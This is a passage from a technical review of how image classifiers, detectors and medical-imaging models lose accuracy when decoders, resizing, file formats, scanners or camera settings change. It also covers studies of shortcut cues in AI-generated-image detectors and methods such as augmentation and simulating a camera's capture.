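The combined losses of 9.97 and 10.67 points are the largest in the benchmark for classification and detection respectively. Resizing accounts for most of the classification loss. The detection loss can't all be attributed to preprocessing, because much of it comes from changes inside and after the network, which the table's other rows omit. A pooling layer shrinks its input, and hardware differs in whether it rounds the output size up or down. That choice alone lowered the object detector's score by 3.14 points. A different method of upsampling inside the network reduced it by 1.66, and a one-pixel disagreement about how to calculate the boxes around objects reduced it by 2.39.

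The separate losses also do not add up. ResNet-50 lost 0.06 points when the switch to 8-bit arithmetic was the only change, but a further 1.09 points when the switch was made on top of the other changes. Larger models usually lost less than smaller ones in the same family. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *RobustMQ* that models designed to run with fewer bits were more sensitive to changes of decoder and resizing method, and that nearest-neighbour resizing did the most harm.

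Standard remedies gave little protection in *SysNoise*. Data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered images, reduced the loss from new decoders and from pooling, but not from resizing or lower precision. Adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to cause errors, increased the loss for 80% of the types of change. *SysNoise* concludes that these changes differ from the noise, blur and attacks that the remedies imitate. Its images of the pixel differences support this, showing that resizing and colour conversion mainly altered the edges and corners of objects, while decoder differences were often irregular.

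Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives, mostly reduced accuracy further. With the TENT method, ResNet-50's average accuracy loss from decoder changes rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points. The researchers suggest that the shift is too small for adaptation to help. They measured both losses against the unadapted model's accuracy, so some of the 4.81 points may be accuracy that TENT would lose even on unchanged images.

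The researchers got better results from a more direct remedy, picking a resizing method at random for each training step. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods tested. A model trained only with Pillow's bilinear method scored 76.6% with that method, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. But the first model was trained on all six methods, so its scores do not show how it would handle a method not used in training.

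### Resizing in current vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the images given to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Resampling and geometric distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 percentage points, while the models mostly tolerated JPEG compression. Inverting the colours lowered scores by an average of 10.1 points on a test that depends heavily on the image, but by only 1.4 on a test of professional knowledge. Removing the image lowered scores on the second test by only 7 to 17 points, so the smaller loss may be partly because the models can answer some of its questions without the image. Many of these alterations are much stronger than a change of decoder, so the losses are not comparable with those in *SysNoise*.

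Resizing an image by one pixel is a much milder change, but it can have an abrupt effect. Many current models use an image's width and height to decide how to divide it into tiles or patches, so one extra pixel can change the whole arrangement. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of images that differed by one pixel in height or width. The extra pixel changed the arrangement in some pairs but not in nearby control pairs. Across seven models and four benchmarks, answers switched between right and wrong 5.59 percentage points more often when the arrangement changed. This figure counts switches in both directions, so it measures instability, not lost accuracy.

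The resize changes the pixels as well as the arrangement, so the researchers varied each separately in four families of models. Changing only the arrangement caused 3.56 to 7.93 points more switches than changing only the pixels. In 59.3% of 300 errors caused by the arrangement, the model could still read the answer from the same internal representation of the image when the prompt told it what to read.

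No single image size suits every model. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) reports that enlarging images to 1.5 times their size with bicubic resizing made several vision-language models more accurate and others less accurate.

### When the format gives away the answer

In the experiment described earlier, Stojnić and colleagues deliberately gave each class of object its own compression level. The builders of several datasets for recognising AI-generated images did something similar by accident when they stored real photographs as JPEGs and generated images as PNGs, a lossless format. A classifier trained on such data can separate the two groups by detecting traces of JPEG compression.

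Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tested this with GenImage, a large dataset of this kind. When they compressed the generated images, classifiers trained on GenImage increasingly labelled them as real. Compression could have caused this by erasing traces left by the image generator, so the researchers also compressed real photographs of faces stored as PNGs. One classifier correctly labelled 80.5% of the PNGs as real, 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs contain no generator traces to erase, so the classifier must have been using compression as evidence that an image was real.

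Image size was a second false cue, because the classifier resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which left different traces on images of different original sizes. Grommelt and colleagues trained new classifiers on real and generated images with matching compression and similar sizes. ResNet-50's average accuracy, measured mostly on images from generators absent from training, rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the number of training images fell from about 320,000 to 75,000.

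A classifier that relies on compression differs from one that compression merely makes less certain. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, separate the two cases by measuring how an alteration $T$ changes the classifier's estimated probability $C(x)$ that an image is generated:

$$\Delta_T(x) = C(T(x)) - C(x).$$

They average this change separately over real and generated images. If compression only hides the evidence, scores in both groups move towards 0.5, one group up and the other down, so the two averages roughly cancel. If the averages do not cancel, compression is pushing images towards one answer. For example, averages of +0.1 for real images and −0.1 for generated ones would mean that the classifier is less certain but has no bias. Averages of −0.5 and −0.6 would mean that compression makes almost everything look real.

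Ricker and colleagues tested six published classifiers with two kinds of compression, enlarging, shrinking, rotation and conversion to greyscale. None was completely free of bias. One classifier, AIDE, became more accurate on one dataset as compression increased, even though its scores were shifting towards "real" for both groups. The higher accuracy would have counted as an improvement in an ordinary robustness test.

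Later researchers have tried to remove the cue. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on uncompressed real and generated images, and on a version of GenImage in which the generated images have compression similar to the real ones. The main experiments in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still use JPEGs for real images and PNGs for generated ones. As a further check, the researchers retrained their detector only on PNGs and reported consistently high performance on PNGs and two levels of JPEG compression. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image as a JPEG with identical quantisation tables. The files then have matching headers, but traces of earlier compression may remain because, as Grommelt and colleagues note, images that were already JPEGs are compressed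 twice and the others only once.

The problem persists in newer tests. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined the first 250 real and 250 generated images in one collection. All the real images shared one quantisation table and all the generated ones shared another, so a program could tell them apart from the file header alone. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy compression seemed to raise one method's AUROC by 0.022. After the researchers re-encoded all the images in the same way, the gain halved to 0.011, and most of what remained came from a single image generator. The format had distorted the scores, but correcting for it did not change the ranking of the methods.

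An out-of-distribution detector may achieve a high AUROC only because it can distinguish file formats, if the familiar images in the test are JPEGs and the unfamiliar ones are PNGs.

### Errors that a fixed check can catch

A fixed check compares a file or a pipeline with a written rule. It doesn't need a statistical estimate of what normal images look like, and it gives the same result every time.

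| Fault | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Empty or unreadable file | The decoder reports an error |
| Wrong number of channels or bits | The header or the decoded array breaks the specification |
| New compression settings | The quantisation table is not on the list from training |
| Changed decoder, resizing method or channel order in the developer's own software | A stored test file no longer gives the expected numbers |
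| Compression or resizing before the file reached the developer, with no record of it | Usually only a statistical test |
| A different camera that writes the same kind of file | The header, if it names the camera; otherwise a statistical test |

Severe file faults often stop the software without any special check. All five detectors in *Fusion Under Component Failure* failed on a text file renamed as a JPEG, an empty file and a file with a corrupted checksum. Valid files can also cause failures. In Iglovikov and Kosarevsky's tests, one of the 12 decoders rejected all 276 WhatsApp images that contained an empty table marker. Nine of the 12 failed to return a normal RGB image from a valid JPEG with four colour components. These tests cover only two unusual patterns, but they are a good reason to try a new decoder on real files before deploying it.

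Developers can catch changes that file headers don't record by storing a test image with the exact array the original pipeline produced from it, then checking after every software update that the pipeline still produces the same array. A patch of pure red in the image reveals a swapped channel order, and fine stripes reveal a new resizing method. The test covers only the developer's own pipeline, so it can't detect compression that a hospital or website applies before sending its images.

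A range check proves an error only when a value breaks a stated limit. A pixel of 1.3 is wrong if the model expects values from 0 to 1, but a single image whose brightest value is 0.0625 might be a photograph taken at night. A developer can confirm the mistake in the 12-bit example if the header records both the 16 bits reserved for each pixel and the 12 used, as in the DICOM format for medical images. Without such a record, a developer could infer the mistake statistically from thousands of images that never exceed 4,095, but not with certainty.

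Headers can also be misleading. Ricker and colleagues excluded one set of generated images because they had been compressed as JPEGs before being saved as PNGs. A file-type check would have accepted all of them. The evidence of the earlier compression remained only in the pixels, and finding it takes a statistical test.

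## Accuracy lost when the device changes

Changing the capture device can reduce a model's accuracy far more than changing the decoder or resizing method usually does, although some models lose almost none. The loss depends on the model and the two devices. In many studies, the devices also recorded different patients or places, so the loss can't be attributed to the change of device alone.

### A retinal model on a second make of scanner

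De Fauw and colleagues designed a two-stage model to read optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to record the retina in three dimensions. A segmentation network first gives every point in the scan one of 15 labels, which cover anatomy, signs of disease and image artefacts. A classification network then receives only this map of labels and recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation.

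The segmentation network learned from 877 scans in which eye specialists had outlined tissue by hand, usually in about three of each scan's 128 slices. It then produced tissue maps for 14,884 scans with known diagnoses, and the classification network learned from those maps. Because the classification network never receives brightness values, a new scanner can affect it only by causing errors in the map.

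All of these training scans came from Topcon machines. The researchers then tested the model on scans from two other manufacturers, before and after adding some of the new scans to the segmentation network's training data. They left the classification network unchanged when they adapted the model to the Heidelberg machine.

| Test scans | Scans added to segmentation training | Wrong referrals | Error rate |
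|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | None | 55 of 997 | 5.5% |
| Heidelberg | None | 54 of 116 | 46.6% |
| Heidelberg | 152 from Heidelberg | 4 of 116 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss | None | 10 of 61 | 16.4% |
| Zeiss | 6 from Zeiss | 6 of 61 | 9.8% |

The original segmentation network labelled the unfamiliar texture of the Heidelberg scans as extra layers of retina, so the maps it passed to the classification network showed layers that were not there.

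Differences between the patients scanned on Topcon and Heidelberg devices can't explain most of the gap in accuracy. The researchers selected both groups from the same hospital trust with the same criteria, and changing only the segmentation network reduced errors on the same 116 Heidelberg patients from 54 to 4. Five retina specialists, who also had a photograph of the retina and clinical notes, made 2 to 4 errors on these patients.

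The smaller differences are less certain. With 116 patients, an observed error rate of 3.4% is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%, so the retrained model may be no better on Heidelberg scans than on Topcon ones. The improvement on the Zeiss machine amounts to four scans. De Fauw and colleagues chose the Heidelberg machine partly because its scans differed so much from the originals, so 46.6% is not a typical loss for a new scanner. They excluded scans with severe artefacts, which may have lowered the error rates.

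The model contained five separately trained copies of the segmentation network. On Topcon scans, the copies agreed where the structures were clear and differed where the image was ambiguous. On a Heidelberg scan, before retraining, the five copies produced very different maps. Training had pushed them towards the same answers on Topcon scans but hadn't required them to agree on images unlike Topcon scans. After retraining, they agreed on most structures in the example and differed mainly in one region beneath the retina's pigment layer. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that such disagreement could serve as an automatic quality check, although an example scan doesn't show how often it would catch a wrong referral.

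Splitting the model in two reduced the work of adapting it to a new machine, which took 152 new scans with hand-drawn outlines but no new scans with confirmed referral decisions. The split did not improve accuracy on the original machine, where a single network going straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%. This approach works only if the map contains everything the diagnosis requires. A disease visible only in fine texture within one tissue type would not show up on a map that gives the whole area one label.

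### Separating the device from the hospital

In many datasets, each hospital uses its own scanner. For *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images*, a study of a breast-cancer marker, one institution supplied 300 images from an Aperio GT450 DX scanner, another supplied 100 from a KFbio scanner and a third supplied 82 from an Aperio AT2. If a model did worse on the KFbio images, one could not tell from these data whether the scanner, the staining or the patients caused the drop.

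Let $R(d, h)$ be a model's error rate on patients from hospital $h$ whose images come from device $d$. A comparison of device A at hospital 1 with device B at hospital 2 measures the sum of two effects:

$$R(B,2) - R(A,1) = [R(B,2) - R(A,2)] + [R(A,2) - R(A,1)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the device. The second is the effect of the hospital, including its patients, its sample preparation and how its experts assign labels. Suppose the error rate is 5% at hospital 1 and 15% at hospital 2. If the staff at hospital 2 rescan their slides on device A and the error rate falls to 13%, the device accounts for 2 percentage points of the increase and the hospital for the other 8.

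Paired captures, in which different devices record the same subject, directly measure the effect of changing the device. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, for a total of 2,400 aligned images. The tissue and the correct answer are the same in every set of five, so any difference in a model's output comes from the scanning. That difference can come from the scanner's processing software and compression as well as its lens and sensor, so paired captures measure sensor shift and format shift together.

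Pairing is harder when a second capture would expose a patient to more radiation or require another long examination. A researcher can instead keep the test images fixed and change the scanner that supplied the training images. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports breast MRI results that allow this comparison. The table gives the mean AUROC over ten training runs. AUROC here measures how well the model ranks patients, rather than how well a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs.

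| Training scanner | Tested on GE scans | Tested on Siemens scans |
|---|---|---|
| GE | 0.836 | 0.764 |
| Siemens | 0.796 | 0.791 |

The columns show that training on the matching make of scanner helps in both cases, by 0.040 on GE scans and 0.027 on Siemens scans. Across the rows, the GE-trained model loses 0.072 on Siemens scans, while the Siemens-trained model gains 0.005 on GE scans. Both models score higher on the GE test scans, perhaps because those patients are easier to classify, so the row differences don't show that Siemens scans make better training data. The standard deviations range from 0.085 to 0.138, so all these differences are uncertain.

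The same study found that the scanner had almost no effect in two CT datasets of head and neck cancers. The researchers conclude that the image features needed for the task look similar on different scanners. CT's common brightness scale, which ordinary MRI lacks, may contribute to this similarity.

### Paired scans in pathology

Pathology is well suited to paired captures because a stained slide can go through several scanners without involving the patient again. Earlier work had already suggested that scanners matter a great deal. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tested a standard detector of dividing cells on images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners. The F1 score combines correct detections ($TP$), false detections ($FP$) and misses ($FN$):

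$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Models trained on the same scanner as the test images averaged 0.683, compared with 0.325 for models trained on a single different scanner.

Aubreville also measured how different the scanners' images were, using a quantity derived from the proxy A-distance. This distance is usually $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell two sets of images apart. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. The measured differences did not reflect the loss in performance, so the model does not necessarily fail on a scanner whose images are easy to recognise.

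Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, trained networks to grade how abnormal cell nuclei looked in images of breast tissue. Each image exists in two versions, one from an Aperio scanner and one from a Hamamatsu scanner. The researchers trained on Aperio images only and tested on both versions of 120 images, 38 with low, 60 with moderate and 22 with severe abnormality. They also converted the images to greyscale in several ways to see whether removing colour would reduce the loss of accuracy. The table gives the F1 scores for two networks, VGG19 and the transformer Swin-B. ACSRM is the researchers' own greyscale method, which bases the conversion on relationships among the pixels.

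| Network and input | Test scanner | Low | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, colour | Aperio | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| VGG19, colour | Hamamatsu | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Swin-B, colour | Aperio | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Swin-B, colour | Hamamatsu | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Swin-B, ACSRM greyscale | Aperio | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Swin-B, ACSRM greyscale | Hamamatsu | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

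The tissue is identical in both versions, so the scanner caused the drop. Srisermphoak and colleagues describe the greyscale Swin-B network as the best at generalising, mainly because of its F1 score of 0.45 on severe cases. It recognised 14 of the 22 severe Hamamatsu images, while the colour VGG19 network recognised 3. But its F1 score implies that it labelled about 40 images severe, about 26 of them wrongly. Across all three grades, it classified 46 of the 120 Hamamatsu images correctly, compared with 41 for the colour VGG19 and the 60 that would have been correct if every image had been labelled "moderate".

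These networks performed poorly even on the original scanner, and the researchers left colour variation out of the training to show the effect of colour. A network trained with the usual colour variation would probably lose less accuracy on a new scanner.

### Foundation models across scanners

Many recent pathology systems start from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large collection of tissue images. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a much smaller classifier uses to make a particular diagnosis. Developers hope this broad training will make the embeddings less sensitive to differences in staining and scanners.

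Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, tested six foundation models and an ordinary network, ResNet50, on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. They scanned eight slides of each type, all stained at one hospital, on Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3D-Histech machines. One scan was unavailable, which left 335 images. For each model, they trained one classifier per scanner on the same slides, then tested all three classifiers on the same 280 Aperio images.

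All the test images came from an Aperio scanner, and performance was generally best when the training images did too. Accuracy dropped noticeably for ResNet50 and three foundation models (CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM) when the training images came from either a Hamamatsu or a 3D-Histech scanner. Two other foundation models, TITAN and UNI-v2, stayed accurate with training images from any of the three scanners. Each classifier learned from only about 112 slides, and the experiment doesn't show how the models would perform on Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech test images.

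A separate set of slides shows that accuracy can remain stable even when a model retains information about the scanner. Chai and colleagues sent sections of one tumour of each type to 30 hospitals for staining, then scanned the stained slides on the same three machines. In a two-dimensional plot of UNI-v2's embeddings, the points grouped by diagnosis, and within each diagnosis they formed three clusters that matched the scanners. TITAN's embeddings showed little separation by scanner. A detector using UNI-v2's embeddings might therefore flag a new scanner even if the classifier's accuracy had barely changed.

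### Stable rankings can hide changed decisions

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger paired test in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They scanned 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners, which gave 1,920 images, and tested 13 pathology foundation models and a ResNet trained on everyday photographs. Two of the scanners were the same Hamamatsu model, which provides a check on how much two units of one model differ. The images from these two looked indistinguishable. They trained the classifiers for tumour grade and common biomarkers on a separate collection of 825 slides from many hospitals.

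AUROC stayed largely similar across the scanners, but calibration did not. A classifier is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 70% probability of having a biomarker, about 70% have it. For example, suppose that two of four patients have the biomarker and the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Patient | Has the biomarker | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
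| 2 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | No | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | No | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The classifier ranks the patients in the same order on both scanners, with the positive patients above the negative ones, so its AUROC is 1 on each. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds both positive patients on scanner A but misses patient 2 on scanner B. A hospital that checked only the AUROC before replacing its scanner would not notice this drop in sensitivity.

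Thiringer and colleagues found that none of the models was reliably robust to a change of scanner, and neither a larger model nor a larger training set guaranteed improvement. Models trained on both images and text seemed more robust than the others but were not among the most accurate at the diagnostic tasks. A developer who chose a model by accuracy alone might therefore get one that is more sensitive to the scanner.

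Individual predictions can change even when the scores from different scanners agree closely overall. *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* describes a model that predicts EGFR mutations in lung cancer from tissue images. The researchers imaged 323 specimens on six scanners, using two magnifications on one of them. Correlations between the scores from different scanners ranged from 0.867 to 0.951. With a fixed threshold, the predictions from five of the six scanners agreed for 90.4% of specimens, so the result for about 31 specimens depended on which of those five was used. Changing only the magnification on one scanner altered the prediction for 7.1% of specimens. A small change can move a score near the threshold across it, so some disagreement is likely even between very similar devices.

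### Models that kept their accuracy

*Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* (Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of stable accuracy. The researchers trained a model to outline tumours on 20,270 images from 4,305 patients, made with two types of scanner. They then tested it on slides from a separate group of patients with bowel cancer, which they had scanned on five machines. They measured its agreement with a pathologist's outline using the Dice coefficient, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two outlined areas. The average ranged only from 82.9% to 84.6% across the five scanners.

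That range is small compared with the disagreement between pathologists. On 304 breast-cancer slides, two pathologists' outlines had an average Dice coefficient of 77%, versus 91% for two sets of outlines that one of them drew about two years apart.

The training set was large and included two scanners, which probably helped. The task may also depend less on fine detail than finding individual dividing cells does. The model first shrinks each image to one pixel per micron, roughly a quarter of the resolution of many slide scanners in each direction. This averages out much of the noise and sharpening that differ between scanners.

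On a different kind of sample, small fragments of bladder tumour, the same model outlined no tumour on 108 of 332 slides, although every slide contained one. The researchers attribute this mainly to the size of the fragments, because a later processing step removes weak, small detections. Testing on several scanners would not have revealed this problem if all the slides had contained large pieces of tissue.

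*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports similar stability for another model that predicts EGFR mutations. On slides from one health system, the AUROC was 0.870 with a Philips scanner (294 slides), 0.877 with an Aperio (241) and 0.884 with a Pramana (259). All three scanners were used on 224 of the slides. The AUROC was lower at two other hospitals, at 0.772 (95 slides) and 0.808 (76). These two samples are small, but the differences between hospitals are several times larger than the 0.014 difference between scanners.

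### Losses between hospitals

Accuracy can fall at a new hospital even if the scanner stays the same. Chai and colleagues tested their tumour classifiers on 813 slides from many hospitals, all scanned on Aperio machines, as the training slides were. TITAN's average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 93.2% on slides from the original hospital to 86.9%, and ResNet50's fell from 82.1% to 46.6%. Differences in staining probably caused much of this loss, but the patients also differed. Virchow's accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 85.9% in this test, but it also lost accuracy in the scanner experiment, so a model that tolerates new staining may still be sensitive to a new scanner.

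Comparisons between hospitals can also make a change of device look harmless or even helpful. Srisermphoak and colleagues trained networks to recognise prostate cancer on slides from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and tested them on slides from Radboud University in the Netherlands. The colour VGG19 network's F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.11 because it found only 6% of the cancerous images, but a Swin-B network using a simple greyscale conversion improved from 0.70 to 0.78. The change of scanner is unlikely to have caused this improvement. The Dutch test images may have been easier for that network, or the labels may have differed. The two institutions had annotated cancer differently, so the researchers had to reduce the categories to "cancer" and "no cancer" to compare them.

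*Domain Shift in Breast DCE-MRI Tumor Segmentation* (Alanazi and Alsharif, 2026) compared two ways of dividing 1,454 tumours from three groups of hospitals into training and test sets. When both sets contained patients from all three groups, the average Dice coefficient was about 0.68. When the test set came from a group left out of training, it was about 0.45. The distance between the model's outline and the expert's, ignoring the worst 5% of points, roughly doubled from 19.7 mm to 41 mm. The second result is a realistic estimate of what may happen at a new hospital, but scanners, scanning protocols and patients all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss a different scanner would cause.

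The association between device and hospital can also mislead a model during training. BIFOLD, an AI research institute in Berlin, reports that pathology foundation models contain enough information to identify a slide's hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a model confidently labelled malignant tissue as normal because the tissue came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. The finding comes from work on the PathoROB benchmark. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the benchmark covers 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres.

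Ordinary test results can hide this kind of error. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, 90% of them malignant at the first and 10% at the second. A model that ignores the tissue and labels every image from the first hospital malignant and every image from the second benign will be right 90% of the time on test images with the same proportions. If the second hospital later becomes a cancer centre and 90% of its images are malignant, the model will be right on only 10% of them, even though neither hospital has changed its scanner.

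### Lidar, satellites and heart recordings

The same problem of separating causes arises outside medicine. If a lidar model is trained on 64-beam data from one city and tested on 32-beam data from another, the test data has different vehicles and streets as well as fewer points. An engineer can isolate the effect of the number of beams by deleting every second beam from the original recordings and retesting the model on the same scenes. Deleting beams doesn't reproduce other differences between the devices, such as range errors or reflection strength. Measuring those requires driving one vehicle with both sensors mounted on it.

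Two satellites rarely photograph the same field at the same moment. If one passes in the morning and the other a week later in the afternoon, the shadows will have moved and the crop may have changed. A useful pair of images must come from passes close together in time, and researchers still have to allow for different viewing angles.

Two electrocardiogram (ECG) recorders can measure the same heartbeat at the same time, which makes it easier to pair their recordings. Paired recordings can also reveal mistakes in the sampling rate. Suppose a network is designed for 500 samples a second and treats 5,000 samples as a ten-second recording. A recorder that takes 250 samples a second needs 20 seconds to produce 5,000 samples. If the heart beats 60 times a minute, those samples contain 20 beats instead of 10, so the heart rate appears to be 120 beats a minute.

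Resampling a recording from 250 to 500 samples a second corrects the apparent heart rate, but it can't restore frequencies of 125 Hz or higher, which the slower recorder couldn't represent. Resampling also can't supply the missing leads if the network learned from twelve-lead hospital recordings and now receives a single lead from a watch. Watch users are also likely to be healthier than hospital patients, so comparing the network's accuracy in the two groups would mix the effect of the device with the effect of the people wearing it.

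## Training and capture methods that reduce the loss

Engineers try to reduce these losses by training on more varied images, changing how the camera takes each picture, converting new images to resemble the training images, or adjusting the model after deployment. Distorting the training images in software costs least because it requires no new device. But a model that improves on these distorted images does not always improve on photographs from a real camera.

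### Software-made corruption

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, an early and widely used test of robustness. It contains the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, degraded in 15 ways. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of each photograph.

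Some corruptions make images much harder to classify than others, so the benchmark divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of $\text{CE}_c$ over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%.

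A classifier can get a low mean corruption error (mCE) by being more accurate on clean images. Suppose a new network has an error rate of 24% on clean images and 44%, 54%, 64%, 74% and 84% at the five severities of one corruption, while AlexNet has 44% on clean images and 56%, 66%, 76%, 86% and 96% at the same severities. The new network's corruption error is its total divided by AlexNet's, 320/380, or 84%, which looks like an improvement. But its increases over its clean error rate add up to 200 points, and AlexNet's add up to only 160. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version that subtracts each network's clean error rate first, which here gives 200/160, or 125%. By that measure, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

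ImageNet-C imitates a new sensor poorly because it alters finished photographs in software. Its Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, while noise from a real camera has already passed through demosaicing, noise reduction and the tone curve. The benchmark's images are also lightly compressed JPEGs, so each noisy image has a little compression damage.

### Training on real captures

ImageNet-ES (for "environment" and "sensor"), the collection of screen photographs by Baek and colleagues, tests whether robustness to digital corruption extends to real changes of light and camera settings. Its 2,000 source pictures cover 200 classes, and half are set aside for testing. The researchers photographed each picture with the room lights on and off. For the first half, they used all 64 combinations of four ISO values, four shutter speeds and four apertures. For the test half, they used all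 27 combinations of three of each. They also took five photographs of each picture with automatic exposure under each lighting condition, because the camera can choose different settings each time. This produced 138,000 photographs of the first half and 64,000 of the test half, or 202,000 in total.

The researchers then fine-tuned (continued training) an existing network, ResNet-50, on several versions of the first half. The heavy digital augmentation in the table combines colour changes with two published methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix blends several simple alterations of an image, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a network with altered internal values. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

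| Images used for fine-tuning | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, with cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with heavy digital augmentation | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half replaced by real captures, no digital augmentation | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half replaced by real captures, with heavy digital augmentation | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

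Heavy augmentation improved accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but slightly reduced it on ImageNet-ES. Training on real captures improved accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by 0.8 on ImageNet-C. A developer who had measured only ImageNet-C would have chosen the wrong training method for this camera.

The test photographs used different ISO values and shutter speeds from the training ones, but they came from the same camera, screen and room. Part of the 6.2-point gain may therefore be specific to that setup, and the experiment doesn't show how much would remain with another camera.

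Augmentation may also help more when it is used throughout a much longer training run. Baek and colleagues tested a published ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They list the first network as also trained on a larger image collection, which may explain part of the difference.

### Simulating a camera

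Photographing thousands of pictures at every setting takes a special room and a lot of time. Kim, Baek and Kim (2026), in *ImageNet-sES*, generated such photographs instead. They trained a separate image translator for each of the 128 combinations of lighting and manual settings in the first half of ImageNet-ES. Each translator was trained on 200 ordinary pictures and 200 real captures using CycleGAN, which trains one network to convert ordinary pictures to the look of the captures and another to convert them back. Training penalises any difference between the original picture and the one converted back, which makes the translator less likely to change the subject.

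The researchers applied the 128 translators to 800 new pictures and repeated the fine-tuning experiment. Without captures, ResNet-50 scored 49.6% on ImageNet-ES. Real captures raised this to 55.5% and simulated ones to 54.7%, so simulation provided most of the benefit of real captures. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, a later and more varied collection, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 17.6% with real captures and to 16.0% with simulated ones.

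This method still needs the target camera. The translators required 25,600 real photographs, 200 for each of 128 conditions, although a developer interested in only a few settings would need far fewer. Kim and colleagues report that two common faults were changing the picture too little and adding false colours. The translators also work on finished photographs and contain no explicit model of the sensor.

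Evidence that the learned styles help on other datasets is weaker. The researchers applied them to CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs, and tested on digital corruptions because no real captures of those pictures exist. The best combination improved accuracy by 6.0 points, but ordinary colour changes alone improved it by 5.0. With heavy augmentation, adding the simulated captures reduced accuracy on the corrupted images by 0.9 points.

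Physical noise simulation instead starts by measuring how the sensor's noise varies with brightness, for example by photographing a chart of grey patches. *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation* (Koren, 2026) describes obtaining the noise model for a camera simulator from a raw image of such a chart. If patches with mean values of 100 and 500 have variances of 56 and 256, the straight line through them has slope $a = 0.5$ and intercept $b = 6$, which are the two constants in the earlier noise formula, variance $= as + b$.

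The program then starts from a clean raw image and adds the noise that a darker exposure would have had. For example, a pixel that collected 1,000 electrons, with a read noise of 5 electrons and a gain of 0.5, has a variance of 1,000 + 25 = 1,025. To simulate a quarter of the light, the program divides the pixel's value by 4, which leaves 250 electrons and reduces the variance by a factor of 16, to 64. A real pixel that collected 250 electrons would have a variance of 250 + 25 = 275, so the program adds random noise with a variance of 211. It then multiplies the result by four times the original gain. The pixel's value is still 500, but its standard deviation has risen from 16 to 33. Finally, the program clips and rounds the values and applies demosaicing, white balance and the tone curve.

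This procedure needs raw images and the target camera's noise constants at each ISO setting, but no labelled pictures from that camera. It can only make an image noisier, so the source images must be cleaner than the ones it imitates. Most labelled collections contain processed photographs, and the raw values can't be recovered exactly from these. Even with raw images, the simulation is incomplete if the manufacturer keeps its noise reduction and sharpening secret. Adding noise also doesn't reproduce differences in lens blur or filter colours.

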